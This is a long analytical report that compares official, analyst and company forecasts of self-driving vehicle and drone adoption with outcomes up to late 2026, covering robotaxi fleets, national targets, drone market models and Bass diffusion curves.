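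On 2 December Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company did not make clear whether this included supervised driving. If the total excluded supervised driving, Tesla must have averaged about 700,000 unsupervised miles a week since early September, well above its highest weekly total as of mid-October.

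Tesla's registrations, like the FAA's drone register, don't show how many vehicles are in use. By late November, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, its robotaxi without pedals or a steering wheel, in Texas, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Tesla added 285 of the cars in one day, three days before Hale's count. Some of the unlogged cars are probably waiting to enter service, and others may be in service but not logged.

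Other American services are smaller. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in San Francisco that November. Its rides were free at first because it needed a federal exemption for its purpose-built vehicle before it could charge. Uber, which mostly offers other companies' vehicles, had self-driving cars on its app in seven cities in August 2026 and expected to have them in as many as 15 by the end of the year, according to Yildirim (2026), *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’*. Uber's counts overlap with Waymo's because passengers in Austin and Atlanta book Waymo's cars through Uber.

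In China, the search company Baidu runs the largest service, Apollo Go. It reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, the same number Waymo had reported six months earlier. 杨 (2026) reported in *百度Q3财报* that Apollo Go covered 30 cities by October 2026 and drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter. That is about 1.6 million miles a week, or two fifths of Waymo's rate in the spring, but the comparison is loose because Waymo's figure covers only miles without a human driver, while Baidu's covers all autonomous driving. Baidu's city count also seems to include places such as London, where it is still testing. Two other Chinese operators, Pony.ai and WeRide, each passed 1,000 robotaxis around the end of 2025.

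### The share of rides and of driving

Robotaxis now have a substantial share of ride-hailing in their strongest cities. The data firm YipitData estimated that they took 15 percent of the value of orders in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*).

Waymo's national share is far lower. Lyft provided about 19 million rides a week in late 2025, including some in Canada and Europe, or about 40 times Waymo's half a million. Uber is roughly three times Lyft's size in the United States, so Waymo has under 1 percent of the country's ride-hailing.

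Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, or 63 billion a week, according to the Federal Highway Administration. Waymo's weekly average in spring and Tesla's best week add up to 4.5 million miles, or one in every 14,000. Waymo has about one in 67,000 of the country's registered vehicles but drives about one in 16,000 of the miles, so its share of miles is about four times its share of vehicles. Its share of miles with a passenger is lower, because many of Waymo's miles in California are driven empty.

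### Trucks and private cars

Driverless trucks are at a much earlier stage. Aurora, an American developer, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in April 2025. Within weeks, at the truck manufacturer's request, it put a person back in the cab to observe but not drive. By January 2026 Aurora had reported about 250,000 driverless miles in total, fewer than Waymo's cars cover in half a day.

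Private buyers have had very few models with a Level 3 system to choose from, and none of these is self-driving in the strict sense. Honda leased 100 such cars in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz began selling its system in Germany in May 2022, at first for motorway traffic below 60 km/h. BMW followed in 2024. In January 2026 Mercedes left the system out of its renewed S-Class.

Tesla said in October that Cybercabs might reach customers by the end of 2026. Dow (2026) objects in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers would not be able to use the car at all.

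### Britain's aim for 2021

The British government set the best-known target in November 2017, when it said in its Budget that it wanted to see "fully self-driving cars, without a human operator" on the country's roads by 2021. In February 2019, the Department for Transport announced that it was on track to meet this commitment. Ministers were by then telling the public what to expect, so it is fair to score the date as a forecast from that point.

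No such car was in service by the end of 2021. In April of that year, the government had proposed a lower standard, under which it might class cars with an automated lane-keeping system as self-driving. The system would have worked only in slow motorway traffic, at up to 37 miles per hour, with a driver ready to take over. No car was approved under this standard before the deadline.

In August 2022 the government set a new aim for deployment of self-driving vehicles to begin in Britain by 2025. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, and ministers then began to speak of deployment in 2026. In June 2025 they brought forward pilots of commercial services without a safety driver to spring 2026, with the full legal regime planned for the second half of 2027.

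Baidu and Lyft began road trials in the London borough of Brent on 28 July 2026, with safety personnel in the cars. They want to offer public rides in 2027 but have no confirmed date, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026). The 2017 aim is therefore almost five years overdue, and the 2022 aim is almost a year overdue. Test cars with a safety driver were on British roads before 2017, but they don't meet the first aim because it specified "without a human operator".

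### Japan's aims for 2020 and 2025

Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, told a science forum in Kyoto in October 2015 that visitors to Tokyo in 2020, the planned year of the Olympics, would see self-driving cars on the streets and be able to ride in them. This was a prediction that Abe had the power to help bring about. The Games took place a year late, and Toyota's automated shuttles carried athletes around the Paralympic village with an operator on board. One shuttle hit a visually impaired judo competitor, and Toyota suspended the service for several days.

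A driverless shuttle has run on a short route beside Haneda airport since 2024, but visitors to Tokyo still can't hail a robotaxi of the kind Abe described. Waymo aims to launch there in 2027 (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Aims to Launch in Tokyo in 2027*).

The government's official roadmaps were more carefully worded than the prime minister's statements, because they specified a level of automation and a type of road. The 2017 edition set targets of Level 3 private cars on expressways and driverless transport services in limited areas by 2020, and Level 4 private cars on expressways by about 2025.

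The first aim was met about two months late. Honda received approval for its Level 3 car in November 2020 and began leasing it in March 2021, but it made only 100 of them, so the aim was met with very little deployment.

The second aim took longer. A service in the small town of Eiheiji began running at Level 4 in May 2023, almost two and a half years late. It used carts that seat a handful of passengers and travel at about 12 km/h along two kilometres of a former railway line. The service is driverless and useful in a town with few bus drivers, but it is very different from what most people understood by self-driving cars in 2020. The third aim, a Level 4 car that a private buyer can use on the expressway, is almost a year overdue.

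Japan also set one of the few numerical targets, which called for driverless services in about 50 places by March 2026, the end of fiscal 2025. In mid-2025 about ten services had a Level 4 permit, which left about 40 to open in nine months.

### China's shares of new cars

Governments generally set dates but not quantities, and China is the main exception. In April 2017 three government bodies, including the industry ministry, published a plan for the car industry. It called for 80 percent of new cars to have at least some driver assistance by 2025, and for 25 percent to have Level 2 or 3 automation. Cars at Levels 4 and 5 were to begin entering the market.

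In October 2020 the country's society of automotive engineers, under the ministry's guidance, published a roadmap with higher targets. Level 2 and 3 vehicles were to make up more than 50 percent of sales in 2025 and more than 70 percent in 2030. Level 4 vehicles were to reach 20 percent in 2030.

These targets were too low for driver assistance. According to the ministry, cars with Level 2 systems made up about 35 percent of new passenger cars in 2022, 57 percent in 2024 and 64 percent in the first nine months of 2025. The error ratio for 2025 is about 0.4 for the 2017 plan and 0.8 for the 2020 roadmap. Their share passed the first target three years early and the second one year early.

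The combined totals for Levels 2 and 3 provide almost no information about Level 3, since Level 2 cars alone could reach them. In February 2020, eleven Chinese government bodies issued a strategy that named the higher levels separately. It called for mass production of Level 3 cars by 2025 and for Level 4 cars on the market in specific environments.

The Level 3 part of the target was not met. The ministry approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, two weeks before the deadline, and only for use on designated roads by companies linked to the manufacturers.

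The Level 4 part of the target was met early. In August 2022, Baidu received permits to charge for rides in cars with nobody at the wheel in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. Robotaxis there grew faster than officials had assumed in 2017 or 2020, when they expected such vehicles only to begin appearing by 2025. Officials had also expected Level 3 to come first, but the companies that could remove the driver went ahead, while carmakers stayed with systems that leave the driver responsible.

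China's target for 2030 is for Level 4 vehicles to make up 20 percent of new passenger car sales. Buyers in China purchase more than 20 million new passenger cars a year, so meeting the target would require sales of more than 4 million Level 4 cars that year. The three largest Chinese robotaxi fleets together probably have several thousand vehicles.

### American and European statements

Anthony Foxx, President Obama's second transport secretary, told a German newspaper at the Frankfurt motor show in September 2015 that he expected driverless cars to be in use around the world within ten years. In August 2016 he told the technology site The Verge that by 2021 autonomous vehicles would be operating across the United States, and that families would be able to call one to take them to work or school.

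The earlier and vaguer prediction did better. By the end of 2025 passengers could ride in driverless taxis in the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, roughly as Foxx described, though in a few dozen cities at most. The 2016 prediction missed, since Waymo's only public driverless service at the end of 2021 was in the suburbs of Phoenix. If "across the country" means ten or more metropolitan areas in several regions, the United States reached that point in 2026, between four and five years late.

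Later policy papers from the Department of Transportation set out principles for automated vehicles and avoided dates of this kind. The main exception was a timeline on the website of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the department's road safety agency. It placed partly automated features such as lane-keeping between 2016 and 2025, and "fully automated safety features", including a highway autopilot, in "2025+".

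Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways without a driver in November 2025, which closely matches the agency's timeline. The match is weak evidence of accuracy, because the timeline gave an open-ended date. On a strict reading, it ruled out only an early arrival, and it would have been equally correct if the service had begun in 2032. It was still a better guide for a reader in 2016 than the secretary's forecast of the same year.

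In its May 2018 strategy for automated mobility, the European Commission expected cars and trucks that could drive themselves in specific situations on motorways to be available by 2020, along with some low-speed vehicles in cities. It expected fully autonomous driving to be standard by 2030. These dates are forecasts more than targets, because the Commission builds no vehicles and was describing what it thought manufacturers would do.

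The first car to fit the strategy's description was a Mercedes that arrived in May 2022, about a year and a half late, and it drove itself only in slow traffic. By 2020, no European buyer could get a truck like the one the strategy described. In December 2020, as the first deadline was about to pass, the Commission adopted a milder aim, to have automated mobility deployed "at large scale" by 2030. Waymo plans to start a service in Munich in 2027 (Holt, 2026, *Waymo is expanding to Germany, with service in Munich planned for 2027*), which would leave three years to reach that scale.

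Dubai's transport authority set the city's goals and could also sign contracts. In 2021 it chose Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to start a service in 2023 and expand to 4,000 vehicles by 2030. Cruise never opened the service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Baidu was running a fully driverless commercial service in the city by the third quarter of 2026, when it doubled its fleet there. The delay was about three years at most, which is short for this group. In 2016 Dubai also set a broader target for a quarter of all journeys to be autonomous by 2030, but that includes trips on its driverless metro, which has run since 2009.

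### Slip by statement

The table measures slip from the end of the year named, and up to early December 2026 where the event has not happened.

| Statement | Type | Date named | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan 2015: self-driving cars for visitors to Tokyo | Forecast | 2020 | 5.9 years so far |
| US 2015: driverless cars in use around the world | Forecast | 2025 | About 0 |
| US 2016: self-driving vehicles across the country | Forecast | 2021 | 4 to 5 years |
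| Britain 2017: cars without a human operator | Target, later presented as a forecast | 2021 | 4.9 years so far |
| Japan 2017: Level 3 cars on expressways | Target | 2020 | 0.2 years |
| Japan 2017: driverless services in limited areas | Target | 2020 | 2.4 years |
| Japan 2017: Level 4 private cars on expressways | Target | 2025 | 0.9 years so far |
| China 2017: 25% of new cars at Levels 2 and 3 | Target | 2025 | 3 years early |
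| EU 2018: self-driving in some motorway situations | Forecast | 2020 | 1.4 years |
| China 2020: Level 4 in specific environments | Target | 2025 | 3 years early |
| Britain 2022: first deployments | Target | 2025 | 0.9 years so far |

The short delays were mostly for statements that specified a narrow task or a limited area, and the long ones were for statements about ordinary people using self-driving cars. This is partly because of the scoring, since 100 leased cars can be enough to meet a narrow aim. If Japan's Level 3 aim counted as met only once any buyer could order a model, its delay would be nearly six years and still growing.

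Officials who made the later statements also had more evidence to draw on. The Chinese officials who set the 2020 aim for Level 4 already knew that Waymo had carried passengers without a driver, and British ministers in 2022 had seen their first date pass. Even so, the British government set its new date only three years ahead and missed that one too.

### Official models of vehicle shares

Very few official bodies have modeled the share of self-driving vehicles in a country's sales or traffic, and the existing forecasts are too long-range to score. The US Energy Information Administration, which forecasts energy demand, considered self-driving vehicles in its *Annual Energy Outlook* for 2018. Its main projection gave them a very small share of new cars even in 2050, and it used separate scenarios to estimate how wide adoption would affect fuel use. The few thousand robotaxis deployed so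 far do not contradict this cautious projection.

A government-backed innovation centre in Britain has produced two market forecasts for the unit that oversees self-driving policy. The 2017 edition valued the British market for connected and self-driving vehicles in 2035 at £28 billion, out of a world market of £907 billion. The update, published in early 2021, cut the world figure to £650 billion but raised the British one to £41.7 billion. Britain's assumed share of the world market doubled from about 3 to 6 percent while the country was failing to meet its own target date. Differences in definitions and prices may explain some of the change.

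The government quoted the update in 2022 when it said that 40 percent of new British cars could have self-driving capabilities by 2035. Those capabilities include Level 3, so the figure is not a forecast of driverless cars. It still implies a very fast rise from about zero in 2026. Battery-electric cars rose from under 1 percent of British sales in 2018 to about 23 percent in 2025, with support from subsidies and later a sales mandate.

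## Market models by trade bodies and analysts

Governments rarely forecast quantities, so many of the numbers that journalists and politicians quoted came from trade bodies, consultancies and market research firms. These forecasters usually estimate how many units buyers will want each year once the market is mature (the ceiling), choose how fast sales will approach it, and multiply each year's sales by a price. A trade body may also convert the spending into jobs. A market with no sales history offers little evidence for any of these inputs, and their errors multiply. If the ceiling, the speed and the price are each twice the correct value, the forecast can be eight times too high.

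### How AUVSI reached $82.1 billion

The Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), the American drone industry's trade body, published one of the best-known drone forecasts in March 2013. At the time, the FAA prohibited almost all commercial drone flights, but Congress had told it a year earlier to open the airspace to drones. *The Economic Impact of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Integration in the United States* (2013) estimated that opening it would bring $82.1 billion in economic benefits between 2015 and 2025 and create 103,776 jobs by 2025. Darryl Jenkins, an airline analyst, and Bijan Vasigh, an economist at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, wrote the report.

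Jenkins and Vasigh began with 30 telephone interviews of about half an hour with people who had more than three years' experience in the field. The estimates varied widely, so they dropped the outliers. Almost everyone thought farming would be by far the largest market, and the interviews pointed to about 150,000 sales a year at maturity, in 2020. For a second estimate, they took the ratio of drone sales to arable land in Japan, where farmers had been spraying crops from unmanned helicopters for two decades, and applied it to American farmland, which gave 165,000 sales a year. They settled on 100,000 and called it conservative.

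The Japanese estimate is hard to reconcile with Japan's own numbers. The United States has roughly 35 times as much arable land, so 165,000 American sales a year correspond to about 4,700 in Japan. In the early 2010s Japan's entire fleet of crop-spraying helicopters was only about 2,500, after twenty years of sales. Even if Japan had bought that whole fleet in one year, the same scaling would give fewer than 90,000 American sales. The estimate is therefore poor support for AUVSI's forecast, although AUVSI wrote that its methods "yielded similar results" and that this gave it confidence.

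Japanese sales had grown by more than 20 percent a year at first and levelled off within about six years. Jenkins and Vasigh expected American farmers to adopt the technology faster because they already knew about it, and assumed that US sales would double in 2016, rise by half in 2017 and then grow by 5 percent a year.

AUVSI estimated direct spending in 2015 at $1.15 billion, 92 percent of it on farm drones. At the assumed growth rates, spending over eleven years totals 36 times the first year's, or $41.6 billion. AUVSI then used a standard model of how money circulates among suppliers and households, which roughly doubled the total to $82.1 billion. For jobs, it divided the 2015 payroll by a wage of $40,000 to get 11,400 direct jobs, then used the same kind of model to raise this to 23,413. With growth to 2025, the figure reached 103,776.

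The result depends heavily on the two early jumps. If sales had grown by 5 percent a year from the start, the same calculation would have produced $32 billion instead of $82 billion.

AUVSI also warned that every year of delay would cost the country more than $10 billion, or $27.6 million a day. That figure is its estimate for 2025 alone, because a one-year delay pushes the whole curve back and drops the last and largest year from the period. By the same arithmetic, a second year of delay would cost $9.6 billion. Much of the money from both years would arrive after 2025 rather than being lost.

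### The conditions and the outcome

Jenkins and Vasigh listed nine conditions for their forecast:

- The FAA writes rules that open the airspace (they assumed 2015).
- The new jobs spread across the states in the same way as existing aerospace jobs.
- Drones create as many jobs among users as they destroy.
- Small manufacturers can raise capital.
- Buyers can get financing.
- Insurers cover the liability.
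- The economy grows by at least 3 percent a year.
- Americans adopt drones as the Japanese did.
- No "other unforeseen factors" intervene.

The last condition makes the forecast impossible to refute, because any miss must have some cause that the forecasters did not foresee. The growth condition failed narrowly, since the American economy grew by about 2.5 percent a year on average from 2015 to 2025. The rules took effect in August 2016 and required pilots to keep drones within sight. This may explain some of the miss, but the forecast also contained an error that different rules would not have corrected.

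AUVSI assumed in its job forecast that American factories would build the drones, but did not list this among its conditions. Its own data soon contradicted this assumption. Before Part 107, companies needed an individual exemption from the FAA to fly drones commercially, and AUVSI reviewed the first 500 that were granted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2015), these exemptions covered 681 drones, of which 446 came from China and 114 from American manufacturers.

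AUVSI's sales forecast closely matched registrations of small commercial drones, but only by coincidence. The forecast was for farm drones alone, while the registrations cover every kind of work, of which farming turned out to be a small part. AUVSI's benchmark of 100,000 farm drones in 2020, growing by 5 percent a year, implies about 128,000 in 2025. Owners registered about 94,000 small commercial drones in 2020 and 126,000 in 2025, which gives error ratios of 1.06 and 1.01.

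The forecast of spending was much worse, because AUVSI assumed expensive machines. Its figures imply about 29,000 farm drones in 2015 at roughly $36,500 each. The 681 drones in the first exemptions cost $9,700 on average, and the Chinese ones about $2,000. According to the Congressional Research Service, the research firm IBISWorld put American civil and commercial drone sales in 2015 at about $125 million, a ninth of AUVSI's forecast for that year. That comparison is harsh on the forecast, because most commercial flying was still illegal. For 2025, 126,000 drones at $9,700 each would come to $1.2 billion, against a forecast of $5.1 billion. The error ratio is therefore about 4, and probably higher, since many registered drones cost far less than that.

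### NASA's table of drone uses

Linkel's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Demand & Economic Benefit Forecast Study*, written for NASA in 2019, covered about 50 possible uses of drones and measured demand in missions a day instead of sales. It drew an S-curve for each use from four inputs: the year the use would start, the years it would reach about 10 percent and about 90 percent of its potential, and the ceiling. Linkel calculated the ceilings with simple arithmetic. For border patrol, for example, Linkel divided 5,971 miles of border into 100-mile flights and assumed three flights a day over each stretch, which makes 179 missions a day.

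| Use | 10% of potential | 90% of potential | Missions a day at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 2017 | 2020 | 47,237 |
| Power line inspection | 2018 | 2022 | 271 |
| Agriculture | 2019 | 2022 | 1,997,706 |
| Property security | 2019 | 2025 | 30,300 |
| Rural parcel delivery | 2024 | 2032 | 5,853,970 |
| Urban parcel delivery | 2026 | 2040 | 4,510,218 |
| Air taxis | 2030 | 2045 | 1,949,926 |

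Linkel expected uses that need only a pilot within sight of the drone to reach 90 percent of their potential by 2022, or about 1.9 million missions a day. Nobody counts drone missions, but the FAA's 2025 survey of operators gives an upper limit. The busier operators, those with more than two registered drones, averaged at most 114 work flights per drone that year. If all 424,516 drones on the active register had flown that often, they would have made about 130,000 flights a day. The forecast for 2022 was therefore still at least 14 times too high in 2025.

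Nearly all of that error comes from agriculture, which accounts for 95 percent of the missions in this group. The other 14 uses total at most about 105,000 missions a day. The true figure is probably lower, but not by a factor of 14. Linkel's estimates for ordinary jobs such as construction and filming were much more reasonable than the headline total.

Rural drone delivery was forecast to reach 10 percent of its potential in 2024, or about 585,000 deliveries a day. Wing, a sister company of Google and one of the largest drone delivery firms, had made around 450,000 deliveries in total by mid-2025.

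The same study's summary table makes rural delivery look even closer. It gives 2025 as the year when low-altitude rural flying as a whole would reach 90 percent. That date is the unweighted average for twelve uses, although parcel delivery, with a date of 2032, accounts for 99 percent of the group's missions. Anyone who read only the summary would have expected more than 5 million flights a day seven years earlier than the detailed forecast showed.

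Linkel also assumed that no level of government would pass laws hostile to drones and that the FAA would keep writing rules. Neither assumption explains the forecast's error on farm flights, which operators could make under the existing rules.

### Other forecasts of the drone market

Some analysts overestimated drone sales, but the consultancy Deloitte underestimated them. In 2015 it forecast worldwide sales of about 300,000 non-military drones that year and did not foresee a "breakthrough year". When the FAA opened its hobby register that December, nearly 300,000 owners in the United States signed up within a month. Some of them had bought their drones in earlier years, but the worldwide forecast was clearly too low.

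An earlier Congressional Research Service report, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS): Manufacturing Trends*, cited a forecast that commercial drones would stay below 2 percent of world drone production through 2022, with military drones making up most of the rest. IBISWorld estimated that civil and commercial drones already accounted for 3.8 percent of American drone sales in 2015, when the FAA still prohibited most business use. Business Insider's forecast that commercial and civil drone sales would grow by 19 percent a year for five years was more accurate. Yearly FAA registrations grew by 14 to 22 percent a year from 2016 to 2020, depending on how the register's incomplete first year is treated. The comparison is loose, because the forecast was for revenue and the register counts aircraft.

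The accounting and consulting firm PwC published the largest drone market figure of the period, $127 billion, in 2016. PwC had added up the value of existing work and services that drones might one day replace, which analysts call an addressable market. News reports often presented the figure as a forecast for 2020. Drone Industry Insights, a German research firm, put the world market that year at $22.5 billion, so PwC's figure would have been more than five times too high as a forecast. But an addressable market has no target date, so the figure can't be scored for accuracy.

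Two other forecasts have not yet reached their target dates. In 2016 SESAR, the European Union's air traffic research programme, forecast that Europe would have 7 million hobby drones and about 400,000 business and government drones by 2050. The United States already has more than 400,000 active commercial registrations, so SESAR's figure of 400,000 may prove low. The Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade body, expects large drones to be a $30 billion industry by 2036, mostly from carrying cargo and passengers. According to JD Supra, the association named regulation as the biggest barrier, as AUVSI had.

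### The S-curve model

Analysts of self-driving cars had even less to work with, since nobody could buy one. Many turned to a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Predicting future insurance markets*, describe it as arguably the most famous model of how innovations spread. It divides buyers into innovators, who buy on their own initiative, and imitators, who buy because others have. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, the share who buy at any moment is

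f = (p + qF) × (1 − F)

The coefficient p measures innovation and q measures imitation. The factor (1 − F) is the share who have not yet bought, so sales slow down as the market fills. Solving the equation gives the share who have bought by time t:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

To turn shares into numbers, the analyst multiplies by a ceiling, m, the total number who will ever buy.

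An invented example shows how much depends on the ceiling and the starting date. In every row below, q is 0.4.

| Ceiling | p | Sales begin | Buyers after three years | Buyers by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.002 | 2020 | 115,000 | 6.7 million |
| 5 million | 0.004 | 2020 | 114,000 | 4.0 million |
| 10 million | 0.002 | 2025 | 115,000 | 2.1 million |
| 5 million | 0.004 | 2025 | 114,000 | 1.8 million |

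After three years of sales, the market with a ceiling of 10 million and the one with a ceiling of 5 million differ by less than 1 percent, so no analyst could tell them apart from the data. After twenty years, the first is almost twice the size of the second. Delaying the start by five years has an even larger effect, cutting the larger market's 2035 figure by two thirds.

Maier and Scherer warn that every method of estimating p, q and m is unreliable early on because there are few observations. Before a launch, forecasters can rely on managers' opinions, borrow the coefficients of similar products, or start from a range of guesses and update it as sales come in. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, reports the view that estimates of the ceiling can't be trusted until the market is halfway to it. It adds that fitted curves tend to flatten too early and too low. The FAA's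 repeated forecasts of saturation erred in the same direction. Analysts of self-driving cars had no curve to fit, so they chose the ceiling themselves, and their forecasts were too high.

Duboz and colleagues at the European Commission, who published slow, medium and fast paths to 2050, disclosed these choices. They set p at 0.002 for every level of automation, a value from earlier studies of new car technologies, and adjusted q to fit adoption figures they had chosen. One of these figures, from a British innovation centre and a Japanese research firm, was that 8 percent of new cars would be Level 3 in 2030. They also assumed that Level 4 cars would reach 1 percent of new sales in 2030, 2035 or 2040, depending on the scenario.

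In the medium scenario, Level 3 cars were to reach 1 percent of new sales in 2025, or more than 100,000 cars. Only Mercedes and BMW offered such a system in Europe, on a few expensive models, so the actual number must have been far smaller. One of the seven experts interviewed had called the Level 3 projection too optimistic and did not expect 1 percent before 2030.

*A General Framework to Forecast the Adoption of Novel Products* (Dubey, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) uses a survey in which 1,495 Nashville residents chose between an ordinary car and a self-driving one that cost 20 to 50 percent more. The paper uses their answers to simulate adoption in the city, where people influence their friends. In the simulation, if the price starts at $40,000 and falls by 5 percent a year, and 90 percent of buyers are satisfied, self-driving cars reach about 85 percent of the market in thirty years.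 If the price falls by 1 percent a year, they reach only 15 to 20 percent.

The survey is far more detailed than the Bass model, but an assumption about prices still determines the result. The answers are also weak evidence because the respondents were judging a product nobody could buy. Farooq, Cherchi and Sobhani (2018) raised this objection to such surveys in *Virtual Immersive Reality for Stated Preference Travel Behaviour Experiments*, and instead put people in virtual reality, where they could cross a street in front of self-driving cars.

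### Self-driving sales in 2020 and 2025

IHS Automotive, a research firm now part of S&P Global, published the longest series of forecasts for sales of self-driving cars. Its first full forecast was for nearly 230,000 sales in 2025 and 11.8 million in 2035, according to *Self-Driving Cars Stepping Into the Industry's Driver's Seat* (2013) in the trade magazine F&I and Showroom. IHS Automotive raised the 2025 figure to 253,000 in an undated infographic.

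In June 2016 IHS raised its forecasts of autonomous car sales to 600,000 for 2025 and 21 million for 2035 (Korosec, 2016, *Autonomous Car Sales Will Hit 21 Million by 2035, IHS Says*). In January 2018 it raised the 2025 forecast again, to nearly a million.

No official count of 2025 sales exists, but the order of magnitude is clear. Carmakers sold no Level 4 cars to private buyers. Waymo's fleet grew from about 700 vehicles in late 2024 to about 2,500 a year later, and Chinese operators added perhaps 2,000. The table uses a generous worldwide figure of 5,000.

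| IHS forecast published | Sales in 2025 | Error ratio | Later sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 230,000 | 46 | 11.8 million in 2035 |
| Undated | 253,000 | 51 | 11.8 million in 2035 |
| June 2016 | 600,000 | 120 | 21 million in 2035 |
| January 2018 | Nearly 1 million | About 200 | 33 million in 2040 |

The forecasts became less accurate as the target year approached, when forecasts normally improve. In *Insider Q&A* (Durbin, 2016), IHS analyst Jeremy Carlson told the Associated Press that the 2016 increase reflected the large sums that carmakers, suppliers and technology firms were investing. He cited General Motors, which had just bought a self-driving startup. Investment is evidence of what companies hope for, and it does fund progress. But investors also read market forecasts, so analysts who raise a forecast because of investment may only be repeating the investors' own optimism.

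IHS also expected several thousand self-driving vehicles in the United States in 2020. Waymo had about 300 vans around Phoenix that year, and only some of them ran without a safety driver. The country reached several thousand in late 2025 or 2026, five years or a little more behind the forecast. IHS's first forecast also had the order wrong. It expected self-driving cars with a steering wheel for the owner before 2025, and cars with no driver controls around 2030, but the first self-driving vehicles in regular service were taxis.

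Navigant Research, another American firm, forecast in 2013 that fewer than 8,000 self-driving vehicles would be sold in 2020. This was correct, but it would have been correct even if none had been sold. Navigant also forecast sales of 95.4 million in 2035, or three quarters of all new cars. IHS, also in 2013, had the same evidence and forecast 11.8 million for 2035, about an eighth of Navigant's figure.

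### Forecasts for 2030 and 2035

The forecasts for 2030 still have four years to run. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) forecast in 2017 that shared, electric, self-driving cars could account for a quarter of American road miles by 2030. The same year RethinkX, a think tank, forecast that such vehicles would provide 95 percent of passenger miles within ten years of regulatory approval, which it expected in 2021. RethinkX also expected the number of passenger cars on American roads to fall from 247 million in 2020 to 44 million in 2030.

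In 2026 self-driving cars cover about one in every 14,000 miles driven. BCG's figure would require that share to grow nearly eightfold every year until 2030, but Waymo's weekly rides have only a little more than tripled in two years. RethinkX could argue that its forecast period has not begun, because no national approval came in 2021. That would defend the conditional forecast but not its date. The number of cars has not fallen either.

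McKinsey, another consultancy, wrote in 2016 that up to 15 percent of new cars sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous. In 2023 its central scenario for 2030 was 12 percent, but that figure included Level 3 cars, which are not fully autonomous. Its forecast for fully autonomous cars had therefore fallen by much more than three percentage points.

Todd Litman, a Canadian transport analyst, was one of the best-known sceptics. He compared self-driving cars with earlier technologies such as automatic transmissions and hybrid engines, which took decades to spread. Farooq and colleagues cite his early projection as 50 percent of sales and 40 percent of all vehicles by 2040. Those shares are hard to reconcile, because a fleet takes years to catch up with sales. In 2017, the transport engineers Bansal and Kockelman reported the projection as 50 percent of sales, 30 percent of vehicles and 40 percent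 of travel, which is more plausible.

Litman's early editions also put self-driving cars at 2 to 5 percent of new sales during the 2020s. With three years of the decade left after this one, the share is still close to zero. Duboz and colleagues note that by 2023 he expected the first commercial sales, at a high price, only in the 2030s, and wide use after 2045. He was more cautious than most forecasters but still too early. Duboz and colleagues likewise found that studies from before 2019 were more optimistic about Levels 4 and 5 than later ones.

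S&P Global Mobility, the successor of IHS, made the sharpest cut. In September 2023 it forecast that fewer than 6 percent of new cars in 2035 would have any Level 4 function, including cars that can only park themselves. In a world market of about 90 million cars, that is fewer than 5.4 million, about a quarter of the 2016 figure. S&P also expected fewer than 800,000 robotaxi sales in 2035 and no Level 5 cars.

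Carlson, who had explained the 2016 increase, also explained the cut. He told S&P Global Mobility that technology firms had been the first to promote driverless cars, and that people assumed the problem was mostly one of sensors and software. According to the firm's article, consultancies shared the excitement, although engineers had protested that even limited autonomy was very hard.

The new forecast of 800,000 vehicles in 2035 is within reach. Sales would have to grow by 66 percent a year from 5,000 in 2025, and Waymo's fleet has lately grown faster than that. To reach 21 million, sales would have to more than double every year for ten years. Carlson's forecast is riskier. He thought yearly volumes in the hundreds of thousands "quite likely" before 2030, which would take growth of about 150 percent a year from 2025.

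In April 2025 the World Economic Forum and BCG jointly forecast that about 4 percent of new private cars would be at Level 4 in 2035. Ten years earlier BCG alone had forecast 12 million fully autonomous cars for 2035, about three times as many. The 2025 forecast also included large-scale robotaxi services in 40 to 80 cities by 2035. Waymo and Baidu already list services in about 45 cities between them, but many are small or still in testing.

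Goldman Sachs forecast in 2025 that the number of American robotaxis would grow from about 1,500 to 35,000 by 2030, and that they would take about 8 percent of the ride-hailing market. Waymo alone now has 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles, slightly more than steady growth towards 35,000 would require at this point. But its rides have grown at about 55 percent a year over the past nineteen months, and going from its current share of about 0.7 percent of American ride-hailing to 8 percent in four years would take growth of more than 80 percent a year.

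## Company launch dates

Some of the analysts' optimism came from the companies themselves. Company promises are easier to check than market models because most specify an event and a year. Agrawal and colleagues collected many of these promises in their 2023 review, along with forecasts by researchers and public bodies.

### A review of 103 dates

Agrawal and colleagues searched four databases for articles and reports published between January 1990 and September 2022 and got 2,421 results. After removing duplicates and articles on unrelated subjects, they read 633 in full and found timelines for automated cars in 100 of them. Since most of these repeated someone else's date, they traced the dates back to their sources. That left 43 publications with 67 original timelines. Six of the timelines were for the automated highways that American engineers planned between the 1960s and the 1990s.

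Agrawal and colleagues searched news reports and press releases from 2010 onwards and listed 36 dated predictions by companies. They also reviewed state laws and found that by July 2022, 43 American states had passed a law or issued an executive order on automated vehicles, but only 19 had a law on testing them. They concluded that more than half the states did not permit testing. That doesn't follow, because a state without a testing law may still allow tests. Their review describes how Google legally tested cars in California before the state had such a law.

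The researchers found that no group's predicted date for mass deployment had come true by September 2022. They marked 23 of the 36 company predictions as unmet, including six from Tesla. They left one other unmarked, Renault-Nissan's prediction of robotaxis for 2020, although its date had also passed.

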